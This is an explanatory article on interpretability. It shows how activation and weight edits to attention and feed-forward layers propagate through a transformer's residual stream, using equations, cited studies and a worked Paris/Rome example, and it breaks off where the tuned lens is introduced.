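# How edits to attention and feed-forward layers propagate through the residual stream of a transformer

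## The residual stream and what it means to edit a layer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers updates this vector. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on each position separately. Each layer uses the stream to compute a new vector, called the layer's write, and adds it to the stream.

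Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can intervene at any layer by adding another vector to the stream, removing the layer's output, or changing the weights that produce it. Researchers do this to find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour, to replace a stored fact, or to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream, so the model's final output reflects both the edit and the changes it causes in those layers.

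### From "The Eiffel Tower is in" to a prediction

Suppose a decoder-only model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token (real tokenizers may split "Eiffel" into pieces). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces this type of model at length. Each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. The vector at "Tower" can therefore hold information about "Eiffel" but not about "is in", and the model must predict the sixth word from the vector at "in".

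The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. The result is the starting stream, $x_0$. Older models also add a position vector here. Most recent models use rotary embeddings, which apply position inside the attention layers instead of adding a vector to the stream (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

Then come $L$ blocks, each with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Block number $\ell$ updates the stream in two steps:

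$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(N(x_{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$x_\ell = x'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell\big(N(x'_\ell)\big)$$

Here $x_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the block, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is what the attention layer adds to the stream, $x'_\ell$ is the stream after that addition, $\mathrm{FF}_\ell$ is what the feed-forward layer adds, $x_\ell$ is the stream entering the next block, and $N$ is normalization. The feed-forward layer reads $x'_\ell$, which already includes the attention layer's output, so an edit to attention in block 10 first affects the feed-forward layer in the same block, while an edit to the feed-forward layer in block 10 first affects the layers in block 11.

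Writing $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the two writes and chaining the blocks together gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

The final residual stream is exactly the sum of the embedding and every layer's write. These terms are not independent, because each layer computes its write from a stream that already contains all the earlier ones.

Normalization rescales the copy of the stream that a layer reads. In its common form, layer normalization, it is

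$$N(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)} + b,$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the entries of one position's vector, $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (RMSNorm, a frequent replacement, skips the mean and $b$ and divides by the root mean square.) Everything here except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. That is why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave normalization out of their block equation altogether. For someone editing a model the division deserves more attention. The stream itself keeps its size, and the next layer sees it shrunk to a standard one. So a write of a given length makes up a smaller share of the reading when the stream is already long, and a very large added vector shrinks everything else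 that the layer reads.

After the last block, the model normalizes the vector at "in" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. Each token $t$ gets a score $z_t$, its logit. The row for "Paris", with the fixed parts of normalization folded in, is the readout direction for "Paris": the further the final vector points that way, the higher the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

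$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their logits. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 15 and "Rome" has a logit of 12 (invented numbers). "Paris" is then $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as "Rome". An edit that raises the logit of "Rome" by 2 cuts this ratio to about 2.7. That is a large change in the distribution, but a program that always picks the most probable token still prints "Paris". If the edit raises the logit by 4 instead, the program prints "Rome".

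### A channel that every layer shares

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) introduced the picture of the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) restates this as a proposition that, in a standard transformer, the stream is the only route between components in different layers or at different positions. A later layer receives the sum of earlier writes to the stream, without a record of which layer wrote which part.

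Some of what Elhage and colleagues conclude from this follows from algebra alone. Ignoring normalization, one can multiply an early layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix. The product, which they call virtual weights, measures how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. A write also stays in the stream until another layer adds its negative.

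Layers can also avoid interfering with each other. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in two language models, found that trained models do this, with earlier layers writing features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read.

The residual stream is crowded, though, because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred of these units per dimension have already had the chance to write to the stream. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components clear space in it. They saw units whose read and write directions are nearly opposite, so that each unit subtracts the signal that activates it. If such units are common, one may subtract what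 an edit adds. Their evidence is suggestive at best, and the models they analysed in detail had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers.

### An attention head: where it looks and what it carries

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and its write is the sum of theirs. At position $i$, one head writes

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

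where $x_j$ is the normalized stream at position $j$ and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in which the head works. The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. To get them, the head computes a query at the current position and a key at each available position, takes the dot products, and runs a softmax so that the weights sum to one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the value path: they determine what the head carries over from a position once it attends there. A head at "in" might put a weight of 0.8 on "Tower". It then writes 0.8 times the transformed "Tower" vector, plus small amounts from elsewhere.

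A head's attention pattern and its value path are separable, and one-layer models show this through a characteristic mistake. The pattern depends on both the token the head attends from and the token it attends to, while the value path depends only on the token it attends to. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely by attending back to "keep", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

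"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposes a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and runs it again with those patterns fixed. In a model without feed-forward layers, and ignoring normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input. A change that travels only along value paths therefore changes the logits in proportion to its size. When the patterns are not fixed, a change that reaches queries or keys also changes the attention patterns. Since the attention weights sum to one, more attention to one position means less to others.

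*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives an example in GPT2-Medium, a small open model. The prompt mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". Attention heads in the middle layers write a signal about the repeated name. That signal alters the queries of later heads, which then attend to Matthew and copy his name to the output. In a second task, naming the colour of one of several listed objects, the same middle-layer signal was present but too diffuse to help. Adjusting four heads raised accuracy on this task from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as the researchers had expected from the first task.

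### A feed-forward layer: units that read and write

The feed-forward layer never looks at another position. In its standard form, without bias terms, it computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $i$ runs over the layer's units. Each unit has a read row $k_i$ and a write column $v_i$, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The dot product with the read row determines how strongly the unit fires, and the unit then adds that multiple of its write column to the stream. Many current models use a gated variant, SwiGLU, in which a second read row helps to set the firing strength. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how to trace behaviours to particular weights, shows that the sum over units keeps its form there.

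Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret this sum as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The read row is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the write column is the value that the layer returns on a match. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen units, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and had graduate students look for what the passages shared. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while those in layers 10 to 16 were more often topics, such as television shows.

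The value half of the reading has weaker support. Geva and colleagues multiplied each write column by the output embedding to find the token it ranks highest, then checked whether that token came next in the unit's top passage. Agreement was close to zero up to layer 10 and rose to 3.5% above it. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most units fail the test even in the upper layers. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 units were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases no single unit's top token matched the whole layer's. Editing one unit therefore usually changes one term in a sum of hundreds. The top 25 passages also cover only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, so it remains unclear what the unit adds on the many inputs that activate it weakly.

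### Four kinds of edit

An activation edit changes the model's internal vectors during a run but not its weights, so the model behaves as before once the edit is no longer applied. A weight edit lasts, and it affects every prompt whose processing uses the changed weights.

To edit a layer by adding a vector, a researcher picks a direction, multiplies it by a strength, and adds the result to the layer's output at chosen positions. Zhang and colleagues describe a common way to choose the direction, which is to average the residual stream over prompts that show some trait and subtract the average over prompts that show its opposite.

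Researchers can remove or replace the output that an attention head or a layer adds to the residual stream. They set this output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to the output that the same component produced on a different prompt.

Weights can also be changed in closed form, where a formula gives the new weights directly, with no training run. The best-known case is the rank-one edit, which adds one outer product to a matrix so that it maps a chosen input vector to a chosen output vector. To make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, one would typically edit a feed-forward layer so that the change takes effect at "Tower", the last token of the subject.

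Training edits a model by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit new examples. A researcher can restrict the updates to selected layers, heads or units, and can add a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other data.

| Edit | What changes first in an attention layer | What changes first in a feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | The write at the chosen positions; the same block's feed-forward layer reads it next | The write at the chosen positions; the next block's attention layer reads it next |
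| Removing or replacing an output | What the heads brought in from the positions they attended to | What the units computed from the position's own vector |
| Closed-form weight change | The pattern, if the change is in $W_Q$ or $W_K$; the content carried, if it is in $W_V$ or $W_O$ | When units fire, if the change is in the read rows; what they add, if it is in the write columns |
| Training | Pattern and carried content together, usually in many heads | Read rows and write columns together, across many units |

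Adding a vector at an attention layer differs only slightly from adding it at a feed-forward layer. Later layers process the vector the same way wherever it was added, so the only difference is whether one more feed-forward layer reads it. The kind of layer matters much more for weight edits, because the weights determine how the write varies with the input. Changing a query matrix redistributes attention among the positions in each prompt, while changing a write column shifts the output in the same direction whenever its unit fires. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues judge localized weight changes to be the stronger and more persistent form of control overall, and activation edits to be less resource-intensive but more sensitive to the prompt. They add that weight changes depend on having picked the right place to edit.

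An edit's total effect on the logits has two parts. The direct effect is what the changed write does to the final readout without passing through later layers. The downstream response is the change in what later layers write because their input has changed. Suppose an edit in block 20 pushes the vector at "in" towards "Rome". Later layers may preserve this change, add to it, or counteract it, and "Rome" replaces "Paris" only if the total effect closes the gap between their logits. If the edit takes effect at "Tower" instead, its direct effect on the sixth word is zero, because the model predicts that word from the vector at "in" and only an attention head in a later layer can carry the change there. An edit to a stored fact at the last subject token therefore depends entirely on the downstream response.

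## What the equations say about a change after it is written

Run a model twice on the same prompt, once intact and once with an edit in block $k$, and subtract the first stream from the second. Let $\tilde x_\ell$ be the edited stream after block $\ell$, and let $D_\ell = \tilde x_\ell - x_\ell$ be the difference, which has one vector for each position. Below the edit, $D$ is zero. Above it, both runs obey the same block equations, so subtracting one from the other gives

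$$D_\ell = D_{\ell-1} + \Delta a_\ell + \Delta m_\ell .$$

Here $\Delta a_\ell$ is what the attention layer writes in the edited run minus what it writes in the intact run, and $\Delta m_\ell$ is the same for the feed-forward layer. If the edit adds a vector $w$ to the feed-forward write in block $k$, then $D_k = w$, and chaining the later blocks together gives

$$D_L = w + \sum_{\ell=k+1}^{L} (\Delta a_\ell + \Delta m_\ell).$$

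An edit to attention in block $k$ has one more term, $\Delta m_k$, from the feed-forward layer of the same block. (A few model families compute both layers from the same input and so lack this term.)

The formula is exact for an edit of any size. The vector $w$ keeps a coefficient of one throughout, so if its direction has faded from the final difference, later layers must have added changes that partly cancel it. For example, Oskin (2026) found in *Through the Looking Glass* that in a 12-layer model, a vector written before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction at the readout.

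### Direct effect and downstream response

Take the dot product of $D_L$ with the readout direction $r_t$ for token $t$, leaving aside for now any change in the final normalization:

$$\Delta z_t \approx r_t \cdot w + \sum_{\ell=k+1}^{L} r_t\cdot(\Delta a_\ell + \Delta m_\ell).$$

The first term is the direct effect and the sum is the downstream response. All the vectors here belong to the position that makes the prediction, so the first term is zero for an edit at "Tower".

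One can measure the terms of the sum by logging every layer's write in both runs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. They skipped a whole layer and recorded how much each later layer's write changed relative to its normal length, keeping the largest value over positions and prompts. Later writes changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and little when it was in the second, but the effect on the model's predictions was about the same. So late layers seem to affect the output mainly through their direct effect, while early layers affect it largely through the layers above them.

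A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point and measured the changes at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. This suggests that the second half is a poor place for an edit at "Tower" that has to change the prediction at "in". The evidence is thin, though, with one model in the main experiment and one kind of text. Removing a layer's normal write is also a different intervention from adding a strong foreign vector.

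### The first-order form, and where it breaks

To predict $D_L$ without a second run, one needs to know how each block responds to a changed input. For a small change, the block's Jacobian $J_\ell$ gives the answer. It is the matrix of derivatives of everything the block writes, at all positions, with respect to the stream that enters it. Then $D_\ell \approx (I + J_\ell)\,D_{\ell-1}$, and so

$$D_L \approx (I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{k+1})\,w .$$

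The identity matrix $I$ carries the old difference forward and $J_\ell$ adds the block's response. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, use the same "identity plus something" form to study how training signals travel through a model. With two later blocks the product multiplies out to

$$w + J_{k+1}w + J_{k+2}w + J_{k+2}J_{k+1}w ,$$

which is the original write, two responses to it, and a response to a response. Twenty later blocks give $2^{20}$ such paths, or about a million. Most are probably negligible, but nothing in the algebra guarantees it.

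The first-order approximation fails when an edit changes a layer's input enough to change the layer's derivative substantially. Suppose a ReLU unit has an input of −0.2, where its derivative is zero. If an edit adds 1 to that input, the approximation predicts no change in the output, but the output rises to 0.8. For attention, the approximation can overestimate the change. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions and an edit raises one score by 4, the approximation predicts a weight of 1.5 for that position, but weights cannot exceed 1 and the true value is 0.98.

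Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested how much this matters in Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks. They reworded multiple-choice questions and compared the streams at the last position before and after. Here the difference comes from the prompt instead of an edit, but it passes through the later layers by the same rule. To predict which rewordings would turn a correct answer into a wrong one, they multiplied the difference at block 32 by the gradient of the correct answer's lead over the other options. The resulting score ranked a harmful rewording above a harmless one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The size of the original lead, which doesn't depend on the difference, did so 87% of the time.

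Near the top of the model the linear forecast did much better. At block 54, Hu and colleagues replaced the last position's vector with the one from the reworded prompt, which moved the answer's lead by 0.90 logits on average, ignoring sign. The gradient missed this effect by 0.18 on average. Averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two vectors cut the miss to 0.13. (In exact arithmetic that average would recover the whole effect, but the model ran in 16-bit numbers.)

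The other positions mattered more than the curvature. Replacing only the last position's vector missed the effect of the full rewording by 0.39 logits on average, out of a typical effect of 1.15. Predicting what happens above block 54 therefore requires the difference at every position that later heads can read.

The length of the difference is a poor guide too. Hu and colleagues split the difference at block 54 into a part along the difference at block 52 and a part at right angles to it:

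$$D_{54} = (1+q)\,D_{52} + s, \qquad s \perp D_{52}.$$

A negative $q$ means the blocks in between have cancelled some of the incoming change, and $s$ is what they have added in new directions. Replacing the direction of $s$ with one from another rewording of the same question that had the opposite outcome, while keeping every length the same, corrected 33 of 44 wrong answers (75%). Random directions turned through the same angle corrected about 39%. In the reverse test, 34% of correct answers became wrong, against about 1% with random directions. Two changes can therefore grow by the same factor through the layers and still have opposite effects on whether the answer is correct.

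### Three routes out of an edit

An edit to a feed-forward layer first changes the stream only at positions where the edited units are active. If the edit adds $\Delta v_i$ to one unit's write column, the stream at position $j$ changes by $f(x_j\cdot k_i)\,\Delta v_i$, which is zero where the unit is inactive. The change affects only position $j$ until a later attention head carries it to other positions.

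What such a head does with the change follows from its equation. Let $u_j = W_O W_V x_j$ be the vector that the head carries from position $j$, so that its write at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}u_j$. If an edit changes both the pattern and the carried vectors, the write changes by

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\Delta u_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,u_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta u_j .$$

An edit that changes only the value path produces only the first sum. Position $i$ receives an average of the changes at the source positions, weighted by how much it already attended to each one, so if it gives a source 2% of its attention, it receives 2% of the change at that source. An edit to the head's own value or output matrix has this effect at all positions in the same block, and no later head is needed to spread it.

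The second sum belongs to an edit of the pattern. The carried vectors stay as they were, and the head mixes them in new proportions. To first order, if the score for position $j$ changes by $\delta_{ij}$, the softmax derivative turns this sum into

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}\,(u_j - \bar u_i),$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the head's current write. Raising the score of one position therefore pulls the write towards that position's vector and away from the present average. If all the attended positions carry nearly the same vector, the edit does almost nothing. The new write is always a weighted average of vectors that were already there, so a pattern edit cannot introduce content that no position holds. It can easily change everything else the head delivers.

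A change to the residual stream at the subject position usually contributes to all three sums, because later heads compute both keys and values from the stream there. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace influence through a head along three branches (keys, values and queries) and through a feed-forward layer along a single branch at its own position. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so an edit that raises every score in a row by the same amount does not change the attention pattern.

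Chen and colleagues made the problem linear by holding all attention weights and feed-forward activations at their values from the intact run, then computed how strongly each component feeds the layers above. To check these scores, they subtracted one component's output from what later attention or feed-forward layers read and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within a layer between the score and the drop in prediction quality was between 0.72 and 0.96. The frozen version is therefore good at identifying which connections matter, but it cannot give the size of a response that consists of changes in the activations.

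A component can also make a large contribution without being specific to the task. When the researchers traced the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, components in the first layer received high scores on every prompt. On matched prompts without the repeated name, the heads in layers 2 to 6 that are known to do the task appeared in the traced routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first layer's share barely changed. Those first-layer components behave like a constant that the model adds regardless of the task.

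### What normalization does to the change

Even a change that stays in the stream untouched passes through normalization before a layer reads it. Take RMSNorm without its learned gain. At one position it is $N(x) = x/\rho$, with $\rho = \lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$ and $d$ the number of entries. Adding $w$ changes the scale as well:

$$\rho(x+w)^2 = \rho^2 + \frac{2\,x\cdot w + \lVert w\rVert^2}{d}.$$

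For a small $w$ the last term drops out, and the new scale is about $\rho\,(1 + x\cdot w/\lVert x\rVert^2)$. Dividing $x+w$ by this and subtracting $N(x)$ leaves

$$N(x+w) - N(x) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(w - \frac{x\cdot w}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x\right).$$

The bracket is $w$ minus its component along the stream. A layer's input therefore changes only by the edit's component perpendicular to the stream, divided by the stream's scale. An edit that only lengthens the stream doesn't change the layer's input, however large the edit is, because $N(cx) = N(x)$ for every positive $c$ (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that real code adds to avoid dividing by zero). Layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the entries, so it removes any part of $w$ that raises them all equally.

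A large edit also shrinks the existing content of the stream that the layer receives. If $w$ is at right angles to the stream and $t$ times as long, the new scale is $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ times the old one, and the old content shrinks by that factor. With $t = 0.75$ it falls to 80% of its former size, and with $t = 3$ to about 32%. This shrinkage alone can make very strong steering vectors damage a model's output, whatever direction they point in.

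The same thing happens at the end of the model. Oskin writes a logit as a sum of components' contributions, each divided by the size of the final stream. If that size goes from $\rho$ to $\tilde\rho$, the logit of token $t$ changes by

$$\Delta z_t = \frac{\rho}{\tilde\rho}\; r_t\cdot D_L \;-\; \left(1 - \frac{\rho}{\tilde\rho}\right) z_t ,$$

where $r_t$ includes the division by the intact scale $\rho$ and $z_t$ is the old logit, with any constant offset left out. The first term is the earlier formula, scaled down. The second pulls every logit towards zero when the stream gets longer, which flattens the distribution even if the edit has nothing to do with the tokens in question. Whether the second term counts as part of the direct effect is a matter of convention. Many analyses freeze the final scale and leave it out.

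Doubling the length of the stream leaves the next layer's normalized input unchanged but halves the layer's sensitivity to any fixed change. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of the few stream entries that grow far larger than the rest, describes magnitude as having almost no effect in the forward direction but a significant one in the backward direction. If one position has an unusually long stream, an added vector that works well elsewhere will have little effect there. Stream length also complicates the layers' own writes. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can match the size of its writes to the stream only on average across tokens, because normalization removes each token's stream length from the layer's input. Its writes are therefore too large for some tokens and too small for others.

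### How fast the stream grows

How much an edit affects a later layer depends on how the stream's length changes with depth. Adding a write $h$ to the stream $x$ changes its squared length by $2\,x\cdot h + \lVert h\rVert^2$, which is positive unless the write points clearly against the stream. If $n$ writes of length one have unrelated directions, their sum has length about $\sqrt n$, so after a hundred such writes, another is only about a tenth as long as the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) concludes that the next write needs a length of roughly $\sqrt n$ to have much effect on the whole.

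This picture fits untrained models. Normalization gives each layer an input of standard size, so the layers write vectors of about equal length and the variance of the stream (roughly, its squared length per entry) grows linearly with depth. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this linear growth in an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exponential growth after the model was trained on 6.3 billion tokens.

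Heimersheim and Turner (2023) reported this behavior in trained models in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. They measured stream lengths in a range of models that were small even for the time. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the length grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A vector that makes up 10% of the stream's length at layer 5 would make up only about 2% at layer 41 if no layer in between added to it.

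Normalization should stop a longer stream from producing longer writes, so the growth must have another source. Heimersheim and Turner found part of it in the weights of GPT2-XL, where the value-path matrices grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention writes. The feed-forward layers were harder to explain. None of their weight norms rose at the expected rate, although the share of active units did rise over part of the depth. Heimersheim and Turner guessed that a model learns this growth because normalization removes the stream's scale from a layer's input. This makes it hard for the layer to cancel an old feature exactly, but it can always reduce the feature's relative size by writing new ones slightly larger.

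The stream usually grows with depth, but not always. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls this growth inevitable in models that normalize only what their layers read, yet Heimersheim and Turner had seen the stream shrink over some stretches in a few models from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. The writes can also grow more slowly than the stream, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. Relative to the stream, each layer's write in that model was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all in the attention layers, and rose again in the last few layers.

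The same paper also reports the angle between each layer's write and the stream it joined. Over most of the first half of the network, layers tended to write against the existing stream, and from the middle on they tended to write along with it. This suggests that early layers remove some of what the stream contains and later layers reinforce it. But the angles come from unedited runs, and layers may respond quite differently to a vector added by an edit.

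*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that in models with 16 and 32 layers, the variance of feed-forward writes grew faster with depth than that of attention writes. If this also holds in large models, scaling a late feed-forward write up or down will move the stream further than scaling an attention write by the same percentage.

Sun and colleagues treat stream growth as a defect. Their analysis puts the growth in variance between linear and exponential, and bounds the total derivative of the model by a product of factors $1 + A/\sigma_\ell + B/\sigma_\ell^2$, where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the stream and $A$ and $B$ are constants. When $\sigma_\ell$ grows exponentially, the factors approach one quickly enough that the product stays below a fixed bound, and the deep blocks do little more than pass on what they receive. $J_\ell$ is small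 there, so later blocks respond little to a late edit. The proof assumes that stream entries and weights are independent and normally distributed, which they are not in a trained model, so I would give more weight to the layer-skipping results from Llama, which support the same conclusion.

Models partly compensate through the learned gains in their normalization layers, the vector $g$ in the formula for $N$. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined 16 pre-trained language models from nine families and found that these gains grow with depth, most clearly in front of the feed-forward layers. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the entries of $g$ follow the same rising curve. A gain that scales nearly all entries equally enlarges an old write in absolute terms, which can be enough to make a unit fire, but the write's share of the total stays as small as before.

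### Paris and Rome in numbers

Take "The Eiffel Tower is in" again, with invented numbers and only two candidate answers. At the last position, "Paris" has a logit of 3 and "Rome" a logit of 1. The gap of 2 gives "Paris" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88.

A feed-forward edit now adds 4 units of Rome at "Tower", where the vector previously had no component on either the Paris or the Rome axis. One unit is the amount that would raise the logit of "Rome" by 1 if added at the last position. The edit has no direct effect on the prediction because "Tower" is not the last position. A later head at "in" attends to "Tower" with weight 0.5 and copies what is there, so it adds 2 units of Rome at "in". This raises the logit of "Rome" to 3, equal to that of "Paris".

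The edit may also change the key at "Tower" and draw more attention there. If the weight rises to 0.8, and the positions losing attention held nothing on either axis, the head delivers 3.2 units, "Rome" reaches 4.2, and its probability is 0.77. In the three sums from before, the value term is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, the pattern term is zero because the original value at "Tower" had no Rome component, and the product term is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. A first-order forecast leaves out the product term, so it predicts a tie when the actual odds favor "Rome" by more than three to one.

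Suppose the edit also makes the final stream a quarter longer, for example by adding a vector perpendicular to the stream and three quarters as long. Both logits shrink by a factor of 1.25, to 2.4 for "Paris" and 3.36 for "Rome". The gap falls from 1.2 to 0.96, and the probability of "Rome" falls from 0.77 to 0.72. Normalization divides both logits by the same number, so it cannot reverse their order, but here it makes the model less confident in "Rome".

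| Case at the last position | Paris | Rome | Probability of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Feed-forward edit, attention weight stays at 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Feed-forward edit, attention weight rises to 0.8 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.77 |
| The same, with the final stream a quarter longer | 2.4 | 3.36 | 0.72 |
| Value-path edit in the same head, weight 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Pattern edit alone, weight raised to 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.12 |

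The value-path edit in the table leaves "Tower" alone and changes the head's value and output matrices so that the head turns the ordinary "Tower" vector into 4 units of Rome. At "in", the head again writes 2 units and produces a tie. The weight of 0.5 cannot change this time, because the head computes its pattern from a stream that the edit has not touched. At "is", where the head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.1, it writes 0.4 units of Rome, which multiplies the odds of "Rome" against "Paris" at that position by about 1.5. A city name isn't needed there, but later heads can pick up the signal.

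The feed-forward edit causes the same spill of 0.4 through this head, as long as the weight stays at 0.1. It also makes the altered "Tower" vector available to every other head above it, which the value-path edit does not. The value-path edit can spill into other prompts because it changes how the head transforms every vector it reads. If the final token of "The Louvre" produces half the response that "Tower" does, and the head attends there with weight 0.5, the logit for "Rome" rises by 1 on a prompt about the Louvre. With the same starting logits, its probability goes from 0.12 to 0.27. A feed-forward edit also affects this prompt if the Louvre activates the edited unit, but the unit's nonlinearity can keep its activation near zero on a partial match, while the value path has no such threshold.

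### A sum of writes is not a linear function

The residual stream at a late layer is the sum of all earlier writes, but adding a vector $v$ at one layer also changes what later layers write. Those writes change because the feed-forward layers are nonlinear, because of normalization, and because attention brings in material from other positions. The new late stream is therefore the old one plus $v$ plus the changes in the later writes, and in general the total difference is not a simple function of $v$. People often call the stream linear because it is a sum, and John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that they are wrong to infer from this that an added vector will have a simple, additive effect at later layers.

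Hewitt also argues that a network need not respond linearly to a change just because its state is a linear combination of layer outputs. In a network with no residual connections, the state at a given layer is also a linear combination of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest, yet such a network does not generally respond linearly to a change in its middle.

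The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee that doubling a vector doubles its effect, that the effect of two edits made together is the sum of their separate effects, or that a direction that raises the score for "Rome" at the final layer also represents "Rome" halfway up the model. The first-order product above is linear in $w$, but its Jacobians depend on the prompt, so even a small vector that works on one prompt may have a different effect on another. Hu and colleagues saw a related dependence on context when they presented each reworded question with its answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four.

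Models may still behave almost linearly in practice. Oskin found that in his 12-layer model, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for three quarters of what a layer adds. Hewitt suspects that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions on which additive edits work, but he objects to taking this for granted. The last step is reliably linear, since the logits are a linear function of the normalized final vector. Finding out how an edit affects anything before that step requires running the edited model.

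## Reading the token distribution layer by layer

To judge an edit's effect, researchers need to know what the intact model would predict and how far that prediction had formed at the edited layer. They get this baseline by converting intermediate states of the residual stream into token probabilities, or by dividing the final logit among the components that wrote to the stream. These methods give different pictures of how a prediction forms, which explains much of the disagreement about whether it forms gradually.

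### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to the stream after an earlier block:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_\ell) = W_U\, N(x_\ell).$$

To apply the logit lens to "The Eiffel Tower is in", one can treat the vector at "in" after block 10, for example, as the final vector and see which tokens it makes most probable. The final stream is $x_\ell$ plus everything later blocks add, so the lens is equivalent to setting those additions to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace the method to a 2020 analysis of GPT-2, where the decoded distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final one.

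The logit lens relies on two assumptions that don't hold in general: that the later writes can reasonably be replaced with zero, and that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the top. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens is also biased toward some tokens regardless of the text. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's own averages. The gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. A token can therefore rise from layer to layer under the logit lens simply because the lens underestimates its probability everywhere except at the top.

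The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

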